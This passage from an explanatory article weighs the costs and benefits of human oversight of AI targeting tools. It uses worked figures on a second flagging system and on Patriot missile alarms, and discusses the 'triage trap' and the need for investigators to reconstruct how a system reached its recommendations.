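A rough calculation shows how much time this might save. Suppose the targeting tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the second system flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Suppose also that a person needs six minutes to check a recommendation and catches 80% of errors. Checking the 170 flagged cases would catch 64 errors in 17 hours, while checking all 1,000 would catch 80 errors in 100 hours. If both systems draw on the same faulty database, however, the second might flag only 20 of the wrong recommendations, and people would catch 16. An outdated record like the one for the Minab school could cause both systems to err. The organisation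 would also depend on two tools instead of one.

Summers acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that a tool can determine which options a commander ever sees, a problem known as the triage trap. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) gives an example in which a screen is full of structures, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and an AI highlights a single building. Summers adds that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system reached its recommendation, as they reconstructed the analysts' assumptions after a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021. His redesign would probably also require governments to trust the technology more than they do today.

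Slower approval can also lead to deaths. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects errors less well in a crisis, when people have incomplete information and hesitation does more harm. Suppose three in ten of a Patriot's missile alarms are really friendly aircraft, each carrying two people, and a one-minute check recognises half of them. The check saves an average of 0.3 lives per alarm. If the delay lets 1% of the real missiles through and each kills 20 people, an average of 0.14 lives are lost per alarm, so checking is worthwhile. If the delay lets 5% through, 0.7 lives are lost, and the Patriot crew should fire without checking.

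The objection is much weaker for a building that planners put on a target list days before an attack, because they can check what it is and consider whether striking it would be wise before any aircraft takes off.
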